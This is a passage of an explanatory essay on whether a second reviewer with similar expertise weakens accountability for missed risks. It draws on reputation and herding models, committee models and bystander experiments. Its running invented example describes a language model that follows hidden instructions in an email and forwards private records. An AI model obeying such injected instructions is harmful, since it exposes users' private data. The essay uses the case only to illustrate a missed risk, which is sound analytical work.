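# Does a reviewer with similar expertise weaken individual accountability for missed risks?

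## What does it mean to be accountable for a risk that a reviewer also missed?

Organisations such as audit firms, hospitals, space agencies and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often have a second person check dangerous or expensive decisions before they take effect. The *decision maker* has authority over the choice and approves it. The *reviewer* examines the decision or the work behind it. The check is meant to catch mistakes, but it may also change who is accountable for those it misses. If both people learned the same methods and read the same evidence, they may overlook the same danger, and each can then blame the other. Psychologists, lawyers and engineers have studied parts of this problem, mostly in somewhat different settings.

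Suppose a safety lead at an AI developer is deciding whether a new language model can go on sale. She has spent her career writing prompts that try to draw dangerous answers out of models, and this model resists them well, so she approves the release. The reviewer has the same testing background and uses the same collection of prompts. He reads her results and agrees. Neither of them tries connecting the model to an email account, as many customers will. Three weeks later, a stranger sends a customer an email with hidden instructions, and the model follows them and forwards private records. A day of testing would have exposed this weakness. It was a *missed risk*, meaning a danger that someone could have found before the decision, that nobody acted on, and that later caused or nearly caused harm.

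### Four things that can change

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation, the forum can question the explanation and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The safety lead faces several forums: her employer, her colleagues, the public, and perhaps a regulator or a court. Bovens points out that forums apply different standards and so tend to reach different verdicts on the same conduct. It therefore helps to split her accountability into four quantities that a researcher could measure separately.

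*Felt responsibility* is how strongly she believes that the outcome depends on her and that she will have to answer for it. It matters most before the release, while it can still affect how hard she looks. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of workplace research, treats felt accountability as a state of mind, distinct from the accountability that an audience attributes to a person. It also notes that some researchers separate responsibility from accountability because only accountability needs an outside audience. Felt responsibility as defined here includes both, and a reviewer could push them in opposite directions. She may feel that the outcome depends less on her because he could catch what she misses, but feel more strongly that she will have to answer for it because he would notice if she were careless.

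*Ascribed blame* is how far observers, such as jurors, colleagues or the public, hold the safety lead at fault. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that people reach such judgements in steps. When they think the harm was unintended, they ask whether the person should have prevented it, and then whether the person could have. The safety lead plainly should have, but whether she could have is more open to argument, and another expert's failure to spot the same risk might count in her favour.

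A *formal penalty* is a sanction that a court, regulator, professional body or employer imposes, such as a fine or dismissal. Bovens describes four ways to choose whom to sanction when many people contributed to a failure. The forum can hold the organisation liable, hold the person at the top responsible, hold any one member answerable for the whole organisation, or judge each individual by what they did. Disciplinary tribunals for doctors take the last approach and assess how far the physician's own work met professional standards.

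*Reputational exposure* is how much less others would think of her ability or integrity if the failure came to light. Unlike blame, which concerns this release, reputation concerns what people will expect of her next time, and they may learn little about her in particular from an error that a respected peer also made. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career fell apart under the publicity without a court having to impose a penalty.

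These four quantities can change independently, so a drop in one is weak evidence of a drop in the others. Suppose the safety lead feels less responsible because a colleague she trusts will read her work. If the regulator fines whoever holds the post, she still pays what she would have paid working alone. If the regulator fines only the company, she may keep her job and salary even though everyone there thinks it was her fault. A tribunal might also suspend her for skipping a required test, while her peers, who would have skipped it too, think no less of her.

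The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having the responsibility to do something, which is a role, from being held responsible for it. The safety lead has that role whether or not there is a reviewer.

### What the two people share

*Expertise overlap* is how closely the reviewer's training, methods and sources of information match the decision maker's. It can be high in one of these respects and low in another. Two testers from rival companies may share their training but none of their prompts. A lawyer who relies on a tester's summary shares a source with the tester and little else. High overlap gives reason to expect *correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that two people or systems tend to make on the same cases, but confirming this requires comparing their actual mistakes. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence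 agencies, mention peer reviewers who fail to catch errors in draft reports because they are "too homogeneous in outlook". They describe this as one way a review process can decay but don't estimate how often it happens.

A reviewer with similar expertise can be independent of the decision maker in one sense but not in another. *Independence of interest* means having no financial, career or social stake in approving the decision. *Independence of knowledge* means relying on different training, methods or evidence from the decision maker's.

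An experiment with pathologists shows that a reviewer with no stake can still lack independence of knowledge. According to UCLA Health, 149 pathologists read slides of skin biopsies from 90 patients, and more than a year later the researchers sent them the same patients' biopsies without telling them so. For a random set of the cases, the researchers also supplied another pathologist's diagnosis. The pathologists had no evident reason to want to agree with the earlier diagnosis, yet it swayed them. The University of Washington Department of Biostatistics warned that a doctor swayed towards a more severe diagnosis may overtreat, and one swayed towards a milder diagnosis may undertreat. Some readers moved away from a correct answer, according to the researcher Elmore, whom Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm, quoted as advising that second readers should not see the first opinion.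 The experiment did not examine who would answer for an error, so it bears on accountability only by showing that the work under review can influence even a disinterested reviewer.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) examined how NASA checked the Shuttle's software. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme's chain of command, but the programme partly funded the office's checks. That funding compromised the office's interest, even if its engineers knew things that the developers did not.

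In engineering, the National Research Council and NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* both divide independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Managerial and financial independence keep the reviewer's interests separate from the developers'. Technical independence comes closer to independence of knowledge, but it requires less. Checkers must form their own understanding of the problem, without the developers' influence, and must use their own tools or separately test any they share, in case a shared tool hides an error. The Council wanted checkers who knew the system or had a related engineering background, so a team could fully meet the requirement even if its members had taken the same courses as the developers. The Council did worry that checkers inside the developer's own company would be prone to the same omissions because they work in the same culture.

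In the invented case, the reviewer would have opened the same collection of prompts even if he owned no shares in the company and had no friends on the project.

### What the reviewer can stop

Reviewers also differ in power. A reviewer who advises gives an opinion that the safety lead may ignore. A reviewer with a veto can stop the release, but it goes ahead if he says nothing. A reviewer who must concur has to record his agreement before the release can happen. A *sign-off* is a recorded approval by a named person that a decision needs before it can go ahead, so a duty to concur requires the reviewer's sign-off as well as the decision maker's. An established example in auditing is the *engagement quality reviewer*, a second qualified person who must approve an audit report before the firm issues it.

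Some rules require a reviewer to look at a case but don't make clear whether the reviewer must agree. CAP Today, a pathology magazine, describes a department where a second in-house pathologist must see every malignancy before the diagnosis goes out. Dr O'Neill, who works there, says he can tell patients who ask for a second opinion that the department has already provided one. That may reassure them, but the second pathologist works in the same department and probably uses much the same methods.

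The invented case required the reviewer's concurrence, and he gave it, but his signature does not show how much control he had. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that a signature counts as approval only if the signer has access to the relevant uncertainties and a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse the action. Hill also separates the authority to approve from accountability, since people sometimes have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it gives a reason to record what a reviewer could see and do as well as what he signed.

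### The claim, its rival and a fair test

Using these terms, a researcher could test the claim that similar expertise weakens accountability by comparing two hypothetical versions of a release. The model, the safety lead's work, the overlooked danger and the harm are the same in both, and each time a reviewer concurs and misses the danger. In the first version, the reviewer shares the safety lead's specialism. In the second, he comes from a different field, such as aviation safety, but is just as able, senior and free of any stake in the release. The claim is that the safety lead is less accountable in the first version, on at least one of the four measures.

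In this design, the outside reviewer should not be a specialist in the missed danger, or observers may shift the blame to him. Felt responsibility has to be measured before anyone knows of the failure, whereas the other three form only afterwards. The danger also has to be the same in both versions, which is not guaranteed in records of real failures. A danger that two different kinds of expert miss was probably hard to spot, and people may forgive them for missing it for that reason alone. Someone comparing real failures could then find less blame where the reviewer had different expertise, and wrongly conclude that the difference in expertise lowered it.

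The rival claim is that a reviewer with similar expertise should make an author more answerable than an outsider would, because the reviewer can tell when the work is poor and can say so. The US Air Force told the National Research Council it believed that the mere presence of a capable checking team gave software developers a significant incentive to do good work, but the Council gave no measurement of this effect. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) contains a similar prediction, also untested, that expecting to explain a decision should matter most when the audience is competent and cares about the reasoning.

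Experiments on audiences complicate both claims. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps, he said, when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues. Some answered in confidence. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were unknown to them, consistently liberal or consistently conservative. People who knew their audience's views shifted their own stated views towards them. People who did not know their audience's views thought in more complex and self-critical ways, provided they had not already committed themselves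 to a position. Those who had committed themselves concentrated on defending their position.

A safety lead respects the competence of a reviewer from her own specialism, which favours the rival claim. But she can also predict which tests he will ask about, which favours the original claim. The experiment is only loosely comparable, because it involved a stranger's politics rather than professional expertise, and nobody in it missed a danger. Both claims could be right about different measures. She might work harder because he will understand what she did, and be blamed less afterwards because he missed the risk too.

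Much of the available research compares people who act alone with people who act with others. In the first experiment of *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, 1,002 participants assigned less punishment to individuals who caused a death with others than to those who did so alone, whether the death was intentional or accidental. In *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*, Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) call it a well-known phenomenon that people feel less responsible when they act with someone else. Results like these cannot settle whether shared expertise matters, because a second person might have the same effect regardless of expertise.

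*Finding fault*, a paper on how people blame members of a losing team, explains why such results are hard to interpret. Each member may be held less responsible simply because more people share the responsibility. Several people failing at the same task may suggest that the task was hard. Or observers may be working out how much each person's contribution affected the result. Adding a reviewer to the safety lead's decision changes all three at once. It also fails as a test of the rival claim, because if she takes more care once she has a reviewer, she may be responding to having any audience, whatever that audience knows.

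Comparing people who decide alone with people whose reviewer shares their expertise can badly mislead, because it doesn't separate the effect of shared expertise from the effect of having a reviewer at all. Suppose observers rate the safety lead's blame at 80 out of 100 when she decided alone, and at 60 when a reviewer from her own specialism also missed the danger. The claim that shared expertise weakens accountability requires a rating above 60 when the reviewer comes from another field. If that rating is also 60, the reviewer's specialism made no difference. If it is 45, sharing a specialism raised her blame, as the rival claim predicts. Studies of people deciding alone can't provide this rating.

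## Why might a reviewer with the same expertise lower the blame for an error?

Economic research on investment managers gives a reason to expect that the safety lead's rating would depend on the reviewer's specialism. These managers also make uncertain choices, and other people judge their competence by the results. If good managers tend to see the same evidence, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. An observer who sees two managers make the same mistake may therefore blame misleading evidence, but has more reason to doubt a manager's ability if she alone makes it.

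Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a model on this idea, which economists call "sharing the blame". They wanted to explain why managers copy one another's investments and ignore their own information, and they thought the model also applied to decisions inside firms. The model bears on reputational exposure, one of the four measures of accountability. It describes what a perfectly rational observer would infer about someone's ability, so it isn't evidence of how jurors or regulators behave.

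### The parts of the model

Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Nobody yet knows the *state*, which is whether the investment is good or bad. Each manager privately receives a good or bad *signal*, which represents the findings of her own research. The signal tends to match the state if her *ability* is high and is noise if it is low. The managers know no more about their own ability than anyone else does.

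The second manager sees the first one's choice before making his own. Once the state becomes public, the labour market revises its estimate of each manager's ability based on both choices and the outcome. The managers care only about that estimate, not about the profits.

The model's key assumption is that able managers each observe "a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). In the version on the slides, two able managers always receive the same signal, even when it is wrong. If a manager and her colleague make the same error, they could therefore both be able people whom the same evidence misled. If she errs while her colleague gets it right, at least one of them must be less able, and the outcome suggests it is her.

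### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the reasoning. A model has a dangerous flaw. The safety lead and her reviewer each have a 1/2 probability of being able. An able person misses the flaw with probability 0.2, and a less able person misses it with probability 0.5.

If the safety lead's and the reviewer's errors are independent, what the reviewer did does not affect how an observer should judge the lead's ability after she misses the flaw. The chance that she is able and misses it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the chance that she is less able and misses it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she misses it with probability 0.35. By Bayes' rule, an observer who learns of her miss should lower the probability that she is able from 0.50 to 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29.

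Now let two able people always see the same thing, as in the model. Both miss the flaw in three kinds of case:

- Both are able: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.
- One is able and the other is not: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- Neither is able: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

The total is 0.1625. The safety lead is able in all of the first group and half of the second, which together make 0.075, so the observer should put the probability that she is able at 0.075 / 0.1625 = 0.46. This barely hurts her reputation. If the reviewer catches the flaw that she missed, the same method gives 0.13, which damages it badly.

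The figure is still 0.29 when averaged over everything the reviewer might do, so a similar reviewer does not protect her reputation overall. But a flaw that both people miss gets more attention than one the reviewer catches. If either person can stop the release, customers are harmed only when both miss the flaw, which is also when her reputation suffers least. It suffers most when the reviewer catches the flaw, but perhaps only a few colleagues ever hear about that.

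The shared errors also make harm more likely, because they raise the chance that both miss a risk from 0.12 to 0.16. That is still less than half her 0.35 chance of missing it when working alone, so in this example even a very similar reviewer is well worth having if he reports what he sees.

All of this depends on able people being the ones who share errors, and in a real specialism the reverse could easily be true. Less able testers might all run only the standard collection of prompts, while able ones each devise their own tests. If two less able people always see the same thing and everyone else errs independently, a joint miss suggests that both relied on the standard collection, so it counts against the safety lead.

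| | All errors independent | Able people share errors | Less able people share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both miss the flaw | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Safety lead able, if both missed it | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Safety lead able, if the reviewer caught it | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

So even in theory, having a reviewer with very similar expertise does not by itself lower the risk to a person's reputation. An observer would need to know whether the best people in the field tend to miss this kind of danger together. The example also fixes the miss rates in advance, which leaves out the possibility that observers learn from a joint miss how hard the flaw was to find.

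### What the reviewer gains by agreeing

So far the reviewer has reported honestly, but Scharfstein and Stein's main result is that he may not want to. We can extend the example to show why. The flaw is now present only half the time. Able people miss a real flaw with probability 0.2 and raise a false alarm with the same probability. For everyone else, both probabilities are 0.5. The safety lead has approved the release, but the reviewer's own tests suggest a flaw. Her clean result and his worrying one cancel out, so the chance of a flaw is still one half.

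The reviewer thinks a flaw is as likely as not. If he objects, observers will put the probability that he is able at 0.53 when he turns out to be right and 0.13 when he turns out to be wrong, because he then erred alone. The average is 0.33. If he concurs, they will put it at 0.46 when there is a flaw, because he was not alone in missing it, and 0.65 when there is none. The average is 0.56, so a reviewer who cares only about looking able will concur.

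If errors are independent, the reviewer's expected reputation is 0.45 whether he objects or agrees, so he has no reason to hide what he saw. Scharfstein and Stein inferred that copying requires able people's errors to be correlated.

In a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this claim was too strong. The tie at 0.45 is a coincidence. It arises because Scharfstein and Stein assumed that a manager learns nothing about her ability from her signal alone, which holds in a symmetric example like this one only if the two states are exactly equally likely. If the chance of a flaw is 0.4 instead of 0.5, a reviewer with independent errors can expect 0.42 by objecting and 0.48 by concurring, so he will concur even without any correlation. He does so because a flaw was somewhat unlikely to begin with and the safety lead's approval has offset his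 only evidence of one.

Correlation strengthens the temptation to concur. If the chance of a flaw is still 0.4 but able people see the same thing, objecting is worth 0.29 and concurring 0.57, so the gap grows from 0.07 to 0.28. This complicates the question of similar expertise, because a reviewer from another field might also keep quiet to protect his reputation, though less often, and his silence would look the same as that of a reviewer from the safety lead's own field.

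Ottaviani and Sørensen did find cases where shared blame is essential. One is a reviewer who privately knows something about how good he is. By their formulas, with the numbers used here and a flaw as likely as not, a reviewer who has reason to put his own chance of being able below about 0.55 will copy whatever the correlation. Above about 0.67 he will not always copy. Between those values he copies only if able people see the same thing. Shared expertise would then matter most for reviewers who are moderately sure of themselves. (Some of the unsure ones may even contradict the first person when they shouldn't, to pass as confident.)

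A reviewer's agreement protects the safety lead's reputation only with people who believe he would have spoken up. The figures for concurring assume that observers take his verdict at face value. Once they realise that he would have signed anyway, they learn nothing from his signature about him or her, as Ottaviani and Sørensen note for a second agent who always copies. Her figure after a miss then goes back to 0.29, the same as if she had worked alone. The flaw also gets through with probability 0.35, as it would without him.

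A reviewer can also have an honest reason to copy the safety lead's approval, because that approval is evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, explain this with a queue of investors who each have an independent private signal and want only to make the right choice. Angela has a good signal and invests. Bob has a bad signal, but he infers from Angela's choice that hers was good. The two signals cancel out, so he tosses a coin. If he invests too, Claire should invest whatever her own signal, because Angela and Bob both seem to have had good signals. David learns nothing about Claire's signal from her choice, so he also invests whatever his own signal, as does everyone after him.

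When people decide in turn and each person's signal is right 55% of the time, the group ends up copying a wrong choice with probability 0.434, only slightly below the 0.45 chance of error for one person deciding alone. This depends on later people seeing earlier choices without the evidence behind them, as when a third or fourth executive signs a release form after looking mainly at the signatures above. A reviewer who reads the test results is better placed, though he may have only the results the safety lead selected.

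Bikhchandani and Sharma also describe "spurious" herding, in which people make the same choice without copying each other because they face the same problem with the same information. They warn that it may be impossible to distinguish this from imitation by looking only at the choices. In the invented release, the reviewer used the same prompts and may have reached his view without considering his career. An investigator who finds two matching signatures could be looking at imitation, a shared blind spot, or two careful people who were unlucky.

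### Committees that close ranks

Even if neither person copies the other, both may want to hide a disagreement afterwards. In *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), two experts exchange views at the same time and then vote on a project that needs both their votes. They care about the project but also about looking competent. Competent members always read the project correctly, so a disagreement shows that at least one member is not competent. Both members therefore prefer to keep it from the public, even the one whose view prevailed.

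Members have an incentive to agree because agreement makes them look more competent. If each of two members is competent with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses, an observer should think each is competent with probability 0.60 after learning that they agreed, compared with 0.33 after learning that they disagreed.

When a launch needs both votes, a launch shows that the two members agreed, whereas a decision to wait might mean that they disagreed. With the same numbers, each member's reputation is 0.60 after a launch and 0.45 after a decision to wait. Visser and Swank conclude that members who care about their reputations will sometimes launch a project they should have held back. They assume that the project looks unpromising before anyone studies it, and that the public sees only the decision and never learns how good the project was. The first assumption does not fit a routine product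 release very well. The second fits the period before any harm occurs, but once a missed risk has caused harm, the public usually knows about it.

Some evidence from central banking is consistent with the united front. Visser and Swank cite research that found dissent in only 8% of votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They also quote a former vice-chairman of the committee who favoured arguing in meetings and showing unity in public. But dissent might also have been rare because discussion persuaded members. In a laboratory experiment, Renes and Visser (2018) found only limited evidence that members form united fronts on purpose.

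Opening the meeting to the public may just move the argument elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that experts who must publish transcripts will meet privately beforehand, and they look for evidence of this in the Federal Open Market Committee. Prat (2002), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models a more general problem with transparency. An employer who can already see the consequences of an expert's choice may be worse off for also seeing the choice itself, because the expert may choose an option that looks much cleverer than the other regardless of what he knows. A sign-off records each reviewer's choice, so it could add to the pressure to conform while also making clear who approved what.

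Colleagues are also an audience, and a better informed one. *Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2023) extended the committee model so that members decide how much information to gather and care what the other members think of them. When members compare their information in a meeting, they can judge each other's competence, which gives them a strong reason to prepare. This supports the rival claim from the previous section, that a reviewer who understands the work makes its author take more care.

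The models so far treat the two people as equals. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023), one expert can start with a better reputation. Each cares how she compares with the other, and they give their verdicts at the same time. Both can be expected to report honestly when their reputations are equal, but the expert with the better reputation has a reason to contradict her own evidence when the gap is large and the truth seldom comes out.

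A reviewer might disagree with a safety lead to gain relative standing, because disagreement hurts the weaker expert's reputation more. Suppose observers think the reviewer is highly expert with probability 0.80 and the safety lead with probability 0.30, and people who aren't highly expert are right 60% of the time. If observers take both verdicts as honest and never learn the truth, agreement raises the reviewer to 0.84 and the safety lead to 0.40, while disagreement lowers them to 0.71 and 0.08. Disagreement lowers the reviewer's own reputation a little but widens the gap between them from 0.50 to 0.63.

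"Similar" in this model means similar standing, not similar training. Two people in the same specialism can have very different reputations, and a famous reviewer may have reasons to disagree that an equal would not have. The result also weakens any general prediction that experts in the same field will cover for each other. People who compete for the same promotion may care a lot about who looks better.

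### How the prospect of a review changes the decision maker

A second opinion can also affect what the first person recommends. In *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011), a government asks an expert whether to start a reform. Only the expert knows whether he is well informed. After the reform starts, the government gets a second opinion and may cancel. If it cancels, it never finds out whether the reform would have worked.

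Without a second opinion, a poorly informed expert is wary of recommending reform because a failure would expose him, whereas nobody can prove him wrong if he advises against it. A second opinion gives him some cover, because if it goes against him and the reform is cancelled, the second opinion might have been mistaken. He therefore recommends reform more often, and the less accurate the second opinion is, the more often he does so.

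In an example based on their equations, half of all experts are perfectly informed and the rest are right 60% of the time. A poorly informed expert whose own evidence favours the reform will recommend it about 67% of the time when nothing can reverse it. The figure rises to about 88% if the government will act on a second opinion that recognises 80% of sound reforms and all unsound ones.

A second opinion can leave the government worse off than having none. This happens when the poorly informed expert is wrong too often to justify the cost of starting a reform on his advice, and the second opinion is only just accurate enough to act on. The government then pays to set up more bad reforms, and the cancellations save too little to offset that cost.

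The second opinion in this model is honest and never misses a real danger, so the two experts never miss a risk together, and the model cannot show who would be blamed if they did. It adds a reason the safety lead might become less careful before the reviewer has done anything. She could approve a doubtful release knowing that, if he stops it, nobody will ever find out whether she was wrong. Unlike in the model of shared blame, it is his objection that protects her. The effect disappears if the truth always comes out. Liu and Sanyal find that the poorly informed expert then simply reports what he sees. An AI developer can often find out the truth by continuing to test a model after cancelling its release.

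Meng and Tian (2020), in *Board Expertise and Executive Incentives*, reach a more favourable view of expert reviewers. In their model, a chief executive studies a possible project and reports to the board, which uses its own expertise to reassess it. The board cannot see how hard she worked, but the two assessments are more likely to match if she did the work, so it is best for the board to pay her more when they match. A more expert board can better tell whether she looked carefully, which gives her a stronger incentive to do so.

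Board expertise also has drawbacks. A very expert board may go ahead with a project after the executive has reported against it. The board then has to offer her a larger bonus to carry out a project that seems likely to fail, which gives her an incentive to make good projects sound worse than they are. If the board's expertise is too low to change the decision, raising it somewhat only makes her pay less predictable, and the firm has to compensate her for that. Meng and Tian expect expert boards to help most in young or innovative firms, where judging projects well matters more than carrying them out.

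Agreement counts in the chief executive's favour here, as it does in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but as a sign of effort rather than ability. The contract can also make her basic pay depend on both assessments, even if the project fails. She could then be better off after a failure that the board also missed than after one it foresaw, and the arrangement would still have made her more careful. This matters for the safety lead because a lower penalty for shared errors may be a by-product of a system that rewards thorough work. But the board in this model always reports honestly, and it learns something useful only if the chief executive has done her part first. If two people could reach the same assessment simply by running the same prompts, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of effort.

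### Did each person's silence matter?

None of these models covers whether the safety lead's approval made a difference to the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure this by defining a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

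For the AI release, each person's score depends on the rule for stopping it. If one objection is enough, the safety lead and the reviewer could each have prevented the harm alone, so each scores 1. If both must object, neither could have stopped it alone, and each scores 1/2. On a panel of five silent reviewers where three must object, each scores 1/3. A reviewer whose advice everyone would have ignored scores 0.

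The scores do not have to add up to 1. When the company adds a reviewer with the power to stop a release, the safety lead's score stays at 1, the same as if she had decided alone. Her responsibility in this causal sense is diluted only if the decision rule makes her objection insufficient to stop the release. The reviewer's training does not affect her score. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, this measure has predicted people's judgements of responsibility in groups better than simpler measures have.

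Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because a person may cause harm without having had any reason to expect it. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and none of them knows which one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman who fired the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold it, each has blame of 1/10.

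On this measure, a similar reviewer can leave the safety lead with more blame than an independent one would. Suppose that after her own clean tests she still thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If she decides alone, her blame for releasing the model is 0.10. If a reviewer can stop the release, harm follows only if he misses the flaw too. In the earlier example, a reviewer with independent errors would do so 35% of the time, which lowers her blame to 0.035. If able people share errors, he would miss 46% of the flaws she had missed, and her blame is 0.046. She has less excuse for relying on him because she should have known that he was likely to overlook the same things. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, she gets less blame with the similar reviewer than with the independent one, because blame there depends on what the miss reveals about her ability and not on what she could reasonably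 expect of him.

The blame then depends largely on whose knowledge counts. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 if he is judged by what he knew. A lawyer would argue that he should have known, because the danger was well documented, and by that standard his blame is high. Chockler and Halpern leave open which standard to apply, and they do not claim to settle moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and on the alternatives a person had. The safety lead never thought of connecting the model to an email account. The reviewer's identical oversight helps her if the standard is what a competent tester in her specialism would have known, but not if it is what a day of testing would have shown.

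## Do people feel less responsible when an equally capable person is checking?

Models of reputation leave out how it feels to share a task. Psychologists have studied this mostly in emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. During the discussion, a recorded voice, presented as another student, began to choke and plead for help, as if having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that nobody else, one other person or four others were also listening, and could not find out what the others were doing. Of the students who thought they were the only witness, 85% went for help before the voice fell silent, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

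Darley and Latané explain this as *diffusion of responsibility*. A lone witness bears all the pressure to act and all the blame for doing nothing, while members of a group share both. Darley and Latané inferred this from how quickly people acted. When they asked, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected what they did. A safety lead who says that having a reviewer doesn't affect how carefully she looks for risks could be just as mistaken, so questionnaires may be a poor way to detect a loss of felt responsibility.

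The closest match to a single reviewer is the group with one other witness, where 62% of 26 women went for help in time, compared with 85% of the 13 who thought they were alone. But Darley and Latané tested speed of response, and the difference in speed between these two groups was not statistically significant. Their evidence for an effect is much stronger with four other witnesses than with one.

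Even so, the percentages show how a second person can add nothing. If two witnesses each have a 62% chance of going for help by the end of the seizure and act independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.38² = 0.86. For five witnesses at 31% each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84. Both are close to the 0.85 for a lone witness, so the extra witnesses only made up for each person being less likely to help. If two witnesses always failed in the same cases, the chance that at least one goes would be only 0.62.

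### Whether the other person could have helped

Darley and Latané also told five women that the other witness was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five went for help in time, taking 60 seconds on average, so none of them left it to the expert. But five people are too few to show much, and the task was only to fetch the experimenter, which, as Darley and Latané point out, anyone can do without medical training. Checking an AI model takes skill, so the reviewer's competence should matter more there.

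Bickman (1971) tested ability more directly in *The effect of another bystander's ability to help on bystander intervention*. Participants who thought they were in an experiment on extrasensory perception heard a woman cry out that a bookcase was falling on her, then a scream and a crash. Some were the only witness. Others believed there was a second witness who either could or could not help. Those who thought the other witness could not help responded as quickly as those who were alone, and both groups responded significantly sooner than those who thought the other witness could help.

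Bickman's experiment is the closest laboratory match to expertise overlap, and it suggests that people relax because they think someone else can deal with the problem. But Bickman varied whether the other person could act at all, not whether the two had similar skills. If the safety lead thinks a tester from her own specialism is more likely to catch her mistakes than an expert in aviation safety, his result suggests she would feel less responsible with the tester. If she thinks they are equally capable, it gives no reason to expect a difference.

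*Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses* (Korte, 1970) reports a similar experiment with a weaker result. Sixty men at a Harvard summer school heard an experimenter apparently have an asthma attack. Half believed that the two other participants were strapped down for physiological recordings and could not leave their rooms. Of these 30 men, 15 found the experimenter, compared with 11 of the 30 who thought the others were free to move. A difference of four people is only marginal evidence. One man who stayed in his room wrote that he suspected a trick and that, if the attack was real, "the other two can take care of him".

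Korte also varied what the men heard from the others. He expected more help when the other two voices recognised the emergency, but only 35% of the men reached the experimenter, compared with 55% when the others were silent. This effect was also marginal. Perhaps people who hear that someone else has noticed a problem assume that person will handle it. A safety lead who hears her reviewer raise a concern might similarly leave him to pursue it.

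A witness's own competence seems to work in the opposite direction. According to *Evolution of altruistic punishment in heterogeneous populations* (2011), Pantin and Carver (1982) and Cramer and colleagues (1988) found that other bystanders did not inhibit people who considered themselves more competent to deal with the emergency. These findings conflict when two experts check the same decision, because the reviewer's skill gives the safety lead a reason to leave the problem to him, while her own skill makes her less likely to do so. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether she thinks she is the more competent of the two, which has no obvious answer when they are equally qualified.

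The bystander effect is well established. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Bystander effect*, the paper also found a weaker effect among highly competent bystanders, but the paper's abstract does not list competence among the conditions that mattered. The abstract does say that bystanders reduced helping less when they were not strangers to each other, which is relevant to colleagues who review each other's work.

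Similarity to other bystanders in ways unrelated to skill has no consistent effect. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a study by Levine and Crowther (2008) in which people watched security footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women than with men, while men were most willing when they were the only man among women. If two testers see themselves as members of the same profession with a shared duty to users, their similarity could make both more careful.

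### How much a release review resembles an emergency

The students in these experiments had no assigned job. The safety lead has a named role, months of notice and a form to sign, and she can ask the reviewer what he has checked. These differences should make it harder for her to assume the problem is someone else's. She also cannot do nothing, as the students could, because the release needs her decision. A reviewer could still affect how many tests she runs before deciding.

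The bystander effect may, however, be stronger in a review than in a dangerous emergency. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect in dangerous situations, and they think this is because people recognise them faster and more clearly as emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants watched a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with a companion did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. A risk that a safety lead might miss is rarely obvious, so it has more in common with the first situation. But the participants in all these experiments had at least heard or seen something wrong, and neither person in the invented release had. The experiments therefore don't measure whether people look for warning signs, which is what mattered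 in the release.

### Sharing a decision

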